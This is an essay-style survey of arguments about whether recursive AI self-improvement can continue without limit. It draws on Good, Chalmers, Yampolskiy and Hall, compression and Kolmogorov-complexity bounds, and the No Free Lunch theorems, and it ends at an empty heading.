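# Whether AI self-improvement can continue without limit

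## What it would mean for self-improvement to be open-ended

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements increase its ability to make further improvements. The standard example in artificial intelligence (AI) is a program that writes or trains a better successor, which is then better at writing or training its own successor. People have long disagreed about whether such a process could continue without limit. Some arguments for a limit concern what any program can compute or prove, while others concern the supply of data, computer chips and good ideas.

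Self-improvement is open-ended if its total gain eventually exceeds any finite level. If there is a finite level that the total never passes, no matter how many steps the process takes, the gain is bounded and that level is a ceiling.

### Good's argument and the step that repeats

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

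Suppose people, doing their best, build the first ultraintelligent machine, M1. By definition, M1 designs machines better than people do, so it can design a better machine, M2. The definition guarantees only this first step, because it compares machines with people and not with each other. For the next step, M2's extra intelligence has to make it a better designer than M1, by enough to produce an M3 that is better than M2. The same has to hold for M3 and every later machine. Good assumes this in his abstract when he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones.

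The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the assumption explicit in *The Singularity*. He argues by mathematical induction that a chain of systems, each more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount, will reach superintelligence. The induction depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives an example of how it might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on) would then never get much past 21%, however many generations followed.

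Chalmers finds the thesis plausible. He points out that Alan Turing's capacity for design was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. This is some evidence that, at one point on the scale, a small increase in ability greatly improves what a designer can produce. It is weaker evidence that the same holds generation after generation, as the induction requires. However, Chalmers does not need it to hold forever. He notes that a hundred or so sufficiently large steps would be enough for superintelligence, so his conclusion can stand even if self-improvement has a limit, provided that the limit is high.

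Good also treated the explosion and the question of a ceiling separately. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He wrote that an "explosive" development in science would follow, and explained in a note that he was referring to its speed, which would far exceed anything science had seen before. Separately, he considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" at the level of fast but uninspired work, and thought it "odds on" that it does not. That ceiling would be below the level of gifted human beings, so his bet does not settle whether there is one far above them.

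### Five claims

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish five claims: that a system improves, that each improvement raises its capacity to make the next, that the improvement accelerates, that it is unbounded, and that it is large compared with something people care about, such as the ability of the best human researchers. A few number sequences can show that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

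A system can keep improving forever and still never reach some levels of performance. For example, its score could run 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, with each step closing half of the remaining distance to 1. The score would rise at every step but never reach 1.

The logarithm of n, by contrast, eventually passes every level, so it counts as open-ended. In base 10 it reaches 3 at the thousandth step, 6 at the millionth and 9 at the billionth. Each further unit takes ten times as many steps as the one before, so the growth is too slow to be called an explosion.

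A process can also accelerate for a while and then stop, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 16, 16. Someone who saw only the first four terms could not distinguish this sequence from endless doubling. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop because resources such as energy run short, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines.

Even acceleration that never lets up is compatible with a ceiling. Let the score start at zero and gain 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, as before, but let the generations get quicker as well: the first takes a year, the next three months, the one after that about three weeks, each a quarter as long as the last. The gain per year now doubles with every generation. The entire infinite series is over in sixteen months, and the score has still not passed 1. Chalmers discusses a case that looks similar and ends very differently.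 There each generation is twice as fast as its creator and also 10% more intelligent, so that an infinite number of generations fits into four years and both quantities pass every finite level. The gains hold at 10% where the others shrink, and that makes all the difference. (He adds at once that the laws of physics rule out extending the pattern indefinitely.)

Feedback alone does not guarantee that a system will keep improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is then applied to its own source code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, for a total gain of about 24%. The next few passes add almost nothing, and then no further gains are possible.

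A process with a ceiling can bring far more change for the people living through it than one without. For example, a process with a ceiling of one million might reach 500,000 in its first step. The base-10 logarithm of the number of steps has no ceiling, but it reaches 500,000 only when the number of steps is a 1 followed by half a million zeros.

### A ceiling on what, with what, and for whom

Whether self-improvement has a ceiling depends on how it is measured. Suppose that a system's error rate halves with each generation. Its accuracy might rise from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and can never pass 100%, but the average number of tasks it attempts per failure would rise from 2 to 4 to 8, with no upper limit. Chalmers makes the general point that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.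 He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, which leaves much room for disagreement about which measures qualify.

Speed needs to be considered separately, because an AI can become faster without expanding the range of problems it could solve given enough time. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) extrapolated from Moore's law, the long-running growth in the computing power that a given sum buys. He estimated that ten years after human-level AI arrived, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

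That range is harder to measure than speed. A program that gives the same answers in half the time and half the memory is strictly better. But when software has to do many kinds of work, any claim that it has improved depends on how one weights the tasks. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy asks how to rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. He concludes that no change is strictly an improvement, only a trade of gains for losses. This is too strong, since a program can become faster and use less memory without getting worse at anything.

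A claim about a ceiling on self-improvement also has to specify whether hardware, energy and data stay fixed or grow. Almost any program does better with more memory or a faster processor, and a process that stalls on one computer may resume on ten. Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive improvement, because the system has become no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the kind it has. Good, however, let his machine improve itself "by becoming larger".

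Whether an AI improves itself also depends on where the boundary of the "self" is drawn. It might enclose one program, a model together with its scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it), or a whole laboratory, including its staff, computers and income. An AI that improves its scaffold without changing the model's internal weights improves itself only if the boundary includes the scaffold. Yampolskiy observes that most of the original source code may be gone after several generations, so "self" can hardly refer to the code. He suggests thinking instead of a system that creates a different system to pursue the same goals better. Good had already remarked that if machines communicated tightly enough, whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition.

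The boundary also determines what counts as outside help. A closed loop here is a self-improvement process that receives no new information from outside after it starts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, uses the phrase differently, for a loop that runs without human review. An AI that designs chemistry experiments, reads the results and retrains itself on them may have no human reviewer, but it takes in new information with every experiment. Several arguments for a ceiling on self-improvement apply only to loops that receive no new information, so they don't apply to a system merely because it lacks a human reviewer.

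Every such loop also needs an evaluator to determine whether one version is better than another. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a suite of tests, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning without one. They distinguish bounded refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended improvement, in which it also changes the criteria of improvement. This distinction is useful, but it does not settle whether the total gain has a ceiling. Measured progress on a fixed suite of 500 tests must end at the top score, while a fixed contest to find ever larger prime numbers has no top score. A system that keeps rewriting its own criteria may also change forever without getting better at anything.

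### Definitions that settle the question, and one that does not

Yampolskiy's 2015 definition is stricter than the one that opens this section. He defines a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better". He argues that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns, with improvements that become more substantial over time, and would therefore be capable of open-ended self-improvement. This conclusion follows from his premises. If no gain is smaller than the one before it, then the total after n steps is at least n times the first gain, and n can be as large as one likes.

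This definition assumes an answer to the question of limits. It excludes a process that grows like the logarithm, which has no ceiling, because its gains shrink. It also excludes a process that doubles its ability twenty times and then stops, even though that would be an enormous advance. Nobody using this definition can ask whether recursive self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, because a process that did would not count as recursive self-improvement. The remaining question is whether anything satisfies the definition, and Yampolskiy wrote at the time that no working software was known to. He also applies the definition inconsistently, since later in the same paper he allows that an upper bound might restrict any such software to a finite number of worthwhile rewrites. The weaker definition, which requires only that improvements raise the capacity for further ones, leaves open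 whether there is a limit.

In the theory of computation, a machine that reaches a threshold called universality can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He separated this from the question of human-level AI. If people can build a machine that equals them, that machine can build another equal, and this may go on forever without any improvement.

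Many researchers thought that no such threshold existed. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference had listed self-improvement among the aspects of AI to study, but for decades afterwards learning programs worked well for a time and then stopped making progress. This record led to the label "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself indefinitely. Hall accepts that the belief was false of many particular machines but asks what justifies extending that conclusion to all possible machines. He also reports an argument from animals, that a chimpanzee will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long it works, and that human learning also goes through fixed phases and then settles. Another argument concerns inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that any learner needs in order to generalize. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow, while weak ones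 leave it too slow for sizable problems, so every usable learner would be limited.

On the other side, Hall cites evolution, which by the same reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life. He presents the scientific community as the most compelling case. Individual scientists die, forget and get stuck in their assumptions, but the community outlives them and can try many sets of assumptions until one fits. This is also his reply to the argument from bias. Hall sees no apparent upper bound on what science can learn, and since a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form a community of such machines, he concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

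The example of science supports less than Hall claims. A few centuries of growth would look the same whether science had no limit or a distant one. Science is also not a closed loop, since it constantly takes in observations from nature and has grown by adding people, instruments and money. If it shows that open-ended improvement is possible, it shows this only for a very large "self" with growing resources and a constant supply of outside information, not for a single program on a fixed computer. Hall himself predicted that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than people had imagined.

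### Why forecasters care

For most of its history, the question mattered little in practice because AI systems did little or none of the work of AI research. They now help develop other AI systems by writing code, running experiments and searching for better algorithms, although people still choose most of the problems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* models what might follow as the result of two opposing effects: more capable systems speed up the research, but each further improvement is harder to find because researchers take the easy ones first.

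A forecast of rapid change over the next several years depends on the feedback being strong, the acceleration lasting for a while and the total gain being large, but the gain need not be unbounded. Such a forecast could still be right if AI could never pass a level a million times above today's. It would be wrong if the ceiling were only slightly above today's systems, or if returns fell off quickly even without a ceiling.

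## The analogy with data that cannot be compressed

One of the simplest arguments for a limit on self-improvement compares it with file compression. No program can shrink every file, because it could then shrink its own output again and again until nothing was left. The argument is that no program can improve every program, including itself, for the same reason. The proof for files is short, but much less of it applies to programs than the comparison suggests.

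### Why no program shrinks every file

A lossless compressor shortens a file so that a decompressor can recover the original exactly. Any file is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. A compressor that shortened all eight would have to give at least two of them the same output, and the decompressor could restore at most one of them from it. The same happens at every length, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. Mahoney (2010) calls this the counting argument in *Data Compression Explained*.

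People who sell miraculous compressors often say that their program shrinks every file above some minimum size, commonly 1,024 bits, as Matt Might recounts in *Impossibly good compression*. But there are 2^1025 files of 1,025 bits and only 2^1025 − 1 shorter strings, so a program that shrank all of these files would give at least two of them the same output.

Most strings can hardly be compressed. Shortening an n-bit string by k bits or more leaves at most n − k bits, and fewer than 2^(n−k+1) strings are that short. A compressor can therefore shorten fewer than 1 in 2^(k−1) of all n-bit strings by that much. For k = 10, that is fewer than 1 in 512.

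A compressor that shortens some files must also lengthen others. Suppose it shortens one file to m bits and never lengthens any. Then all the strings of m bits or fewer have outputs of m bits or fewer, and since no two files can share an output, these strings use up every such output and leave none for the file that was supposed to shrink to m bits. Mahoney points out that the increase can be as small as a single bit, which marks a file as stored unchanged.

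Running a compressor on its own output soon stops making the file smaller. In Might's example, a compressor that always cut files to 80% of their size would shrink a 100-byte file to 80 bytes, then to 64, and after 21 passes to less than one byte. There are only 255 strings of fewer than eight bits, far too few to give each possible 100-byte file its own compressed version. Real compressors gain almost nothing on the second pass because they work by giving common patterns short codes, and their output has few patterns left that the same program could find.

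One program may still be able to compress data that another cannot. Mahoney gives the example of the first million digits of pi. A compressor that treats the digits as random needs about 415,241 bytes to store them, but programs as short as 52 bytes can compute the digits of pi. There is also no general test for whether a string could be compressed further. So a compressor that stops making progress has not necessarily found the shortest possible form.

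### From shorter files to better programs

The corresponding argument about programs does not need the counting. Suppose an improver could take any program for a fixed task, such as sorting one particular list of names, and return another that does the same task in fewer steps. If the first program takes 50,000 steps, the second takes at most 49,999, the third at most 49,998 and so on. After 50,000 rounds the program would take no steps, and the next round would have to reduce that number further. The number of steps cannot fall below zero, so there must be some program that the improver cannot improve. The same argument applies if the improver reduces the program's length in bits instead.

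Among all the programs that sort a given list, at least one takes the fewest steps, and even a more intelligent system cannot write one that takes fewer. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about checkers, which researchers have solved. Once a program plays the game perfectly, it cannot play better.

The proof is valid, but it applies only to a fixed task, and an AI that improves itself may keep taking on new ones. Each task could have a ceiling even if the number of tasks is unlimited. Even sorting lists of any length is not a fixed task in this sense, because a program's running time varies with the length of the list. One program may be faster on short lists and another on long ones, and some functions have no fastest program.

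The computation must also be measured in whole units, because if the measure could keep halving forever, the series would never end. The number of steps is always whole, but the time in seconds need not be, since a faster chip shortens every step.

The series of improvements can be long even though steps are counted in whole numbers. A program that takes 10^15 steps might go through almost 10^15 improvements that each save one step, or 49 that each halve the number of steps. The proof does not show whether the fastest program takes nearly as many steps as the first or a millionth as many.

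Also, the proof only rules out an improver that works on every program, whereas an AI needs to improve only itself, then its successor, and so on for as long as the gains matter. The program on which it finally fails may be far more capable than the one it started with. The online essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* gives the same reply to arguments from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Some theorems in that field show that no program can correctly answer a certain question about all programs, but a self-improving AI has to answer it only for the programs it is working on, and it can try another approach when the analysis takes too long.

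### Programs are not like random strings

The compression proof requires that no two files compress to the same output, because a decompressor must be able to recover the original. Self-improvement has no such requirement, since nobody needs to recover the old program from the new one. An improver can therefore replace any number of slow sorting programs with the same fast one.

Almost no string can be compressed by more than a few bits. But anyone can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, so infinitely many programs do any given task. Only finitely many of them have the minimum length, and all the others could be shorter. The figure of 1 in 512 therefore doesn't measure how rare it is for a program to have room for improvement.

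Even for files, the proportions don't show how well compression works in practice, because people rarely store random strings. The programming podcast CoRecursive describes a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia and gives a compressed size of 110,793,128 bytes, about 11% of the original. By the counting argument, a compressor can shrink fewer than one in 2^(7 billion) strings of that length by that much. Wikipedia is among the exceptions because text is full of patterns, as are images, software and DNA. Might gives an example with three-bit files. If people stored only 000 and 101, a compressor could turn the first into 0 and the second into 1.

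A program is also the product of a particular process, either a person writing code or a training run finding a model's weights. Neither process picks programs at random, and both can stop before reaching the most efficient program possible. How much room for improvement remains depends on those processes, so a counting argument can't determine it.

The analogy also assumes that the measure being improved has a limit. File sizes and step counts are whole numbers that cannot go below zero, so they can be reduced only a finite number of times. Some scores have no upper limit, such as the number of digits in the largest number that a program can factor. Each improvement in that score adds at least one digit, so an endless series of improvements would eventually pass any given level. Such a series may not exist, especially on a fixed computer.

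### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers sometimes run a program on its own code. A compiler, for example, translates the source code people write into machine code a computer can run. An optimizing compiler also rearranges the program to run faster while giving the same outputs. If the compiler is written in the language it translates, it can compile itself.

Suppose an older, non-optimizing compiler translates the source code of a new optimizing compiler. The result, A, can optimize other programs but is itself slow. Running A on the same source code produces B, which does exactly what A does, only faster. Running B on that source code produces C. Because A and B produce the same output from the same source code, C is identical to B, and so is the result of every further pass.

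When an optimizing compiler compiles its own source code, the new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimizations. Compiling the source again with the new compiler therefore brings no further gain.

An exception is a compiler that searches for optimizations until a time limit, because a faster version would find more of them. Suppose, unrealistically, that the speedup is proportional to the amount of searching, and that the original compiler finds enough to make its successor 30% faster. The successor searches 30% more in the same time, so the version it produces is 39% faster than the original. The next is 41.7% faster, and the series levels off just below 43%. If the first speedup had been 100%, however, the later versions would have run at three, four and five times the original speed, and so on without limit. In this simple model, whether the speed levels off depends on how much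 speedup a given amount of searching produces. A real compiler would eventually run out of useful changes, so its speed could not keep growing forever.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed compilers that compile themselves in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang concluded an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but in human civilization as a whole rather than in individuals. Hall holds a similar view of science but expects that a community of machines could also improve itself this way. If Hall is right, Chiang's argument applies to a single program but not to a large population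 of programs.

Another reply, the blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, calls the compiler quite a good analogy but objects to Chiang's example of a person with an IQ of 300 who has to work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. The post answers that a step from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that fifty such steps would be enough. This assumes that the steps do not shrink, although they do in the compiler example. The post's better argument is that a machine-learning model can use more processors, whereas a person cannot attach a second brain. However, those processors have to come from outside the program.

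Some people who expect an intelligence explosion agree that the compiler stalls, but draw a narrower conclusion from it. They argue that it stalls because its improvements do not make it better at finding improvements. It does not understand what a program is for, so it can only speed up the design it is given. They think a system that could invent better designs, including better ways of inventing them, might keep improving where the compiler stops. That seems right, but it leaves open how long such a system would keep finding better designs.

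### All problems at once

The No Free Lunch theorems in learning theory make a similar argument about "every problem" instead of "every file". They concern learners that see some examples and have to predict the rest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that follows directly from counting. An unknown rule turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8 and 11 becomes 11, and has to predict what 0 becomes.

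Most people would guess 0, but a cubic formula also fits the three observations, and it gives 9. In total, 19^16 rules fit them, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct under exactly one nineteenth of these rules. If all rules are equally likely, any guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right. More generally, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that with k possible answers, every algorithm is wrong about unseen cases a fraction (k − 1)/k of the time. To do better than chance, a learner has to favour some rules before it sees any data, a preference called its inductive bias.

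A self-improving system that tries to learn a good bias from experience faces another learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population follows a rule for turning numbers into numbers, and all rules are equally common. Each day, the creatures all receive the same number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered correctly for 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day the number is new, and 18 out of 19 die, the same fraction as on the first day.

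Several writers have used these theorems to argue for limits on AI. Yampolskiy claims that they make a universal search through possible mind designs infeasible, because the searcher has no information to narrow the search. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no learner is general except relative to some distribution of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that generality is intractable in practice. It predicts that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a specialist at predicting protein structures unless it develops specialized internal parts. That exception weakens the claim considerably, since one system could contain many such parts and keep adding more. The argument from inductive bias that Hall reports also depends on requiring one learner to handle every kind of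 problem.

All of this depends on how one weights the problems. If all possible rules are weighted equally, every learner gets the same average score, whether it is a self-improving AI, a child, a scientist or natural selection. Self-improvement cannot raise that score, but the score also cannot be used to tell a good learner from a bad one. A limit on it does not limit anything that people want from AI.

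Real-world problems do not seem to be a uniform sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, connect the theorems with compression. They prove that if the labels in a dataset are random and the dataset is large enough, no model of bounded size can do appreciably better than guessing, because random labels almost never compress. To show that real labels do compress, they used trained image classifiers to store the labels of two standard image collections in much less space than random labels would need, even counting the space for the classifiers. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision, which still learned to make good predictions.

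Those networks' bias was evidently useful well beyond the problems people had chosen it for. Goldblum and colleagues also found that an automatic procedure can choose among many learning algorithms by testing each on data held back from training, with little risk of picking one that did well only by luck. A person therefore does not have to choose the right specialist for every problem. However, this evidence comes from datasets that researchers had already thought worth collecting, and both the bias and the procedure may work less well on the open problems of AI research.

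In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly debated general intelligence. LeCun rejected the concept on the grounds that human intelligence is itself highly specialized. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both points are compatible with a great deal of self-improvement. A system that has to specialize at any given moment can still change what it specializes in, though Hassabis's claim does not extend to systems with fixed resources.

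The belief that the world favours simple rules is an inductive bias, and justifying it by its past success would be circular. Ebtekar and colleagues adopt a version of it called Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they measure it relative to the information the learner already has. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Hall finds this encouraging, because there appears to be no barrier to ever better approximations, and so no fixed level at which learning must stop.

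However, ever better approximations can still be limited by the ideal they approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method can predict better than theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. A learner in a closed loop might therefore get better at prediction forever and never do much better than this ideal. This limit is more serious than those from the No Free Lunch theorems because it does not depend on treating all problems as equally likely. It applies to prediction from given information, so new observations can raise it.

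### Perpetual motion

Yampolskiy draws a looser analogy between self-improving AI and a perpetual motion machine. He suggests that intelligence is a computational resource, like time and memory, and that a system cannot produce more of it for the same reason that a machine cannot produce energy from nothing.

Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because the total energy in a closed system stays constant. An equivalent argument about AI would need some measurable quantity of intelligence that stays constant no matter what a system does to itself. Nobody has stated such a law. Computing time and memory are not conserved in this way. When a programmer finds a way to sort a list in half as many steps, no other computation has to take more steps as a result.

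*What are the limits of superintelligence?* looks for a proof that would rule out unlimited self-improvement as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. It finds only narrower limits, on what computers can compute and on how much computation fits in a given space. It cites evolution as weak evidence that intelligence can increase, since an unintelligent process produced humans from apes. Evolution was not a closed loop, because it had energy from the sun and a whole planet on which organisms were tested. But the sun supplied no intelligence, so if intelligence were conserved, the origin of human intelligence would be hard to explain.

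The closest thing to a conservation law here is a limit on information. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, no algorithm can generate the extra information about the data that it would need to beat their optimum. This limits what a closed loop can learn about the world, but a system can have all the relevant information and still lack ability. For example, the rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but a program that contains those rules may still play badly.

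## Whether a program can build one more complex than itself

A program that writes its successor using only its own code can put into it only what that code already determines, so it is nearly true that the program cannot build anything more complex than itself. Several writers have made this claim and concluded that the program therefore cannot build anything more intelligent either, but that does not follow.

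### The bound on successors

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string that repeats 01 half a million times is a million bits long, but a program of a few dozen characters can print it, so its K is small. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because very few strings of that length can be printed by a much shorter program.

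The online essay *Complexity and Intelligence* warns that the word "complexity" brings to mind a huge machine with countless gears. K measures something much narrower. It ignores running time, so a string that takes a century to compute can have a lower K than one that takes a second. K also depends slightly on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

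A program is a string, so it has a K too. Suppose a program p takes no input and prints another program, q. One way to print q is to take the shortest program that prints p and add an instruction to run its output. If that instruction is c bits long, K(q) is at most K(p) + c, and c is the same for every p and q.

A million generations add far less than a million times the c bits that each generation could add. Printing the nth program in the series takes only the first program, the number n and a short loop that runs each program to get the next. The loop's length doesn't depend on n. Writing n takes about log2 n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, and a standard encoding needs at most log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + 1. For a million generations, that is about 20 bits for the number and fewer than 10 for the rest, which together take less space than four characters of ordinary text.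 A billion generations would add about 41 bits.

The rule is false without these extra bits, but people often leave them out and say that no machine can output a machine of greater complexity. Matt Mahoney made this claim the first of his arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list on the future of AI. In the same discussion, Peter de Blanc gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so at some point one of those machines must build one that is more complex than the first.

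In a reply to de Blanc, Thomas McCabe (2008) accepted the example but thought that neither it nor the corrected rule mattered much for AI. He pointed out that a billion PCs could do vastly more thinking than one PC, although their K is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's.

### Mahoney's model

Mahoney had asked the list for a model in which agents improve themselves and judge their own progress, with no outside test of fitness. In September 2008 the only candidate he knew of was still evolution, which did not qualify because the environment judges fitness. That month he announced a draft paper with his own definition.

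Yampolskiy summarizes the definition of a recursively self-improving program. A goal is a rule that gives every number a score. A program receives a time limit, t, and has t steps to output a number. It has the goal if its score never falls as t increases and always rises again eventually. Another program improves on it, roughly, if it scores higher in the same time. Given the special input −1, each program prints its successor. The first program is recursively self-improving if the series never ends and each program improves on the one before. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, as the loop argument suggests. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

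The scores can still grow without limit. Suppose the goal is to output a large number, and the nth program outputs n times t. Given enough time to do the multiplication, the millionth program scores a million times as high as the first, but its K is only about 30 bits higher, plus a constant. If the nth program output 2^n times t instead, the score would double with every generation while K grew only with log n.

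These programs meet the definition, though nobody would call them intelligent. *Artificial Superintelligence* (Reddy, 2020) gives an example that takes more skill, a program that tries to find large prime numbers within t steps. A limit on K need not limit this program's performance either, because a very good method for finding primes may be short.

Mahoney meant his definition of RSI to cover only closed loops. In a post quoted by Denis (2008) in the thread *A model of RSI*, he wrote that RSI "does not make use of external information not available at the start". He did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as examples. Denis had objected that a program gains almost nothing by rewriting itself, because it could keep its code fixed and store the changes as data. Mahoney conceded that his definitions do not distinguish a self-improving program from any program that has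 a goal and would do better with more time. For example, in the series that outputs n times t, the first program can match the millionth by running a million times as long.

### From complexity to intelligence

The Twitter user @atroyn tried to extend the bound from complexity to intelligence. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes most of his argument and replies to it. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately, so he argues that it must express more of the world's complexity and have a higher K. He adds that if a simpler program could predict equally well, the first program's K was not the minimum for that level of intelligence. To improve itself, a program would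 therefore have to output a successor with a higher K than its own, which he considers impossible.

The last step is nearly right, but the post rejects the claim that a better predictor must be more complex. For a predictor, K is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions from the same observations. The ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, takes little code to specify, even with a scheme for approximating it. Describing exactly which mistakes a poor predictor makes, and when, can take almost any number of bits, so the more complex of two predictors can easily be the worse one.

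One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured points along the ball's path and joins them with straight lines. Another stores the ball's initial position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program stores far fewer numbers and predicts the path better. The commenter adds that a program can contain several megabytes of false data.

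Other commenters start a more careful version of the argument with the simplest possible program at its level of accuracy. No more accurate program could have a lower K, because it would then reach at least the same level with fewer bits. This is correct, but a first program that people wrote or trained is unlikely to be the simplest at its level. Its successors could become more accurate by using the same number of bits better. How much they could improve this way depends on how much of the first program's complexity is useless, which no general method can determine.

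The bound also changes when a program takes in information from outside: K(q) can then be as high as K(p) plus the K of the input, plus a constant. McCabe notes that the input to any real device is enormously complex. Mahoney estimates that human genes contain about 10^7 bits of information and that a brain can learn about 10^9 bits, so the difference has to come from experience. One commenter objects that if the argument applied to systems that receive information, it would also rule out a child's learning.

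Mahoney's estimate also suggests that the bound is not very restrictive in practice. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, so an AI model with more than that much incompressible content would already have room for as much information as a person learns, even if its successors never gained any more.

However, adding bits does not always improve a program. A program that copied a million coin flips into its successor would raise the successor's K by about a million without making it better at anything. Some facts also have to come from outside the program. If someone flips a coin and hides it, a program cannot find out how it landed by building a more intelligent successor.

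### Capable of it eventually

K does not measure running time, and this matters even for a program that receives no input. One commenter compares two versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, one after a single game and the other after 10^20 games. They have almost the same K, because the same code produces both and only the number of games differs. But someone who wants a strong opponent today needs the version that has already played 10^20 games.

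The same confusion affects a proof by contradiction that Yampolskiy gives. Let R1 be a program that cannot solve a certain problem. Suppose R1 rewrites its own code and can then solve the problem. R1 did the rewriting, so the rewriting could count as part of R1's method of solution, and R1 could solve the problem after all. This contradicts the assumption, so R1 cannot make any change that would let it solve the problem. Yampolskiy also states the argument informally, saying that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. Mahoney had included nearly the same argument in his 2008 list.

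The proof is valid if "can solve" means "would solve by some route, given unlimited time". But people usually want to know what a system can do by a certain date. Suppose that R1 needs 1,000 days to solve one problem of a certain kind, but could spend 100 days writing R2, which solves one in a day. In the proof's sense, R1 could solve these problems from the start, but it could not solve one within a week until it had written R2. Solving a hundred of them would take R1 100,000 days directly, or 200 days if it wrote R2 first.

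Adding a deadline to the definition removes the contradiction. R1 cannot solve the problem within a week, because even building R2 and having it solve the problem takes 101 days, but R2 can still solve it in one day once it exists. Another comment on the LessWrong post makes a similar point about @atroyn's argument. A machine can perhaps build only machines it could simulate, but the real machine may run much faster than the simulation.

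Even without a deadline, the proof does not limit how capable R1's descendants could be. It implies only that R1 is as capable as the best of them.

In his version of the argument, Mahoney also said that an agent that could reliably test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. But some problems seem to be hard to solve and easy to check. In a later post, Mahoney gave the example of finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product. A program that cannot find them can still multiply two proposed factors and compare the result. He doubted this was enough for self-improvement, because he thought choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

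### What a simple predictor cannot do

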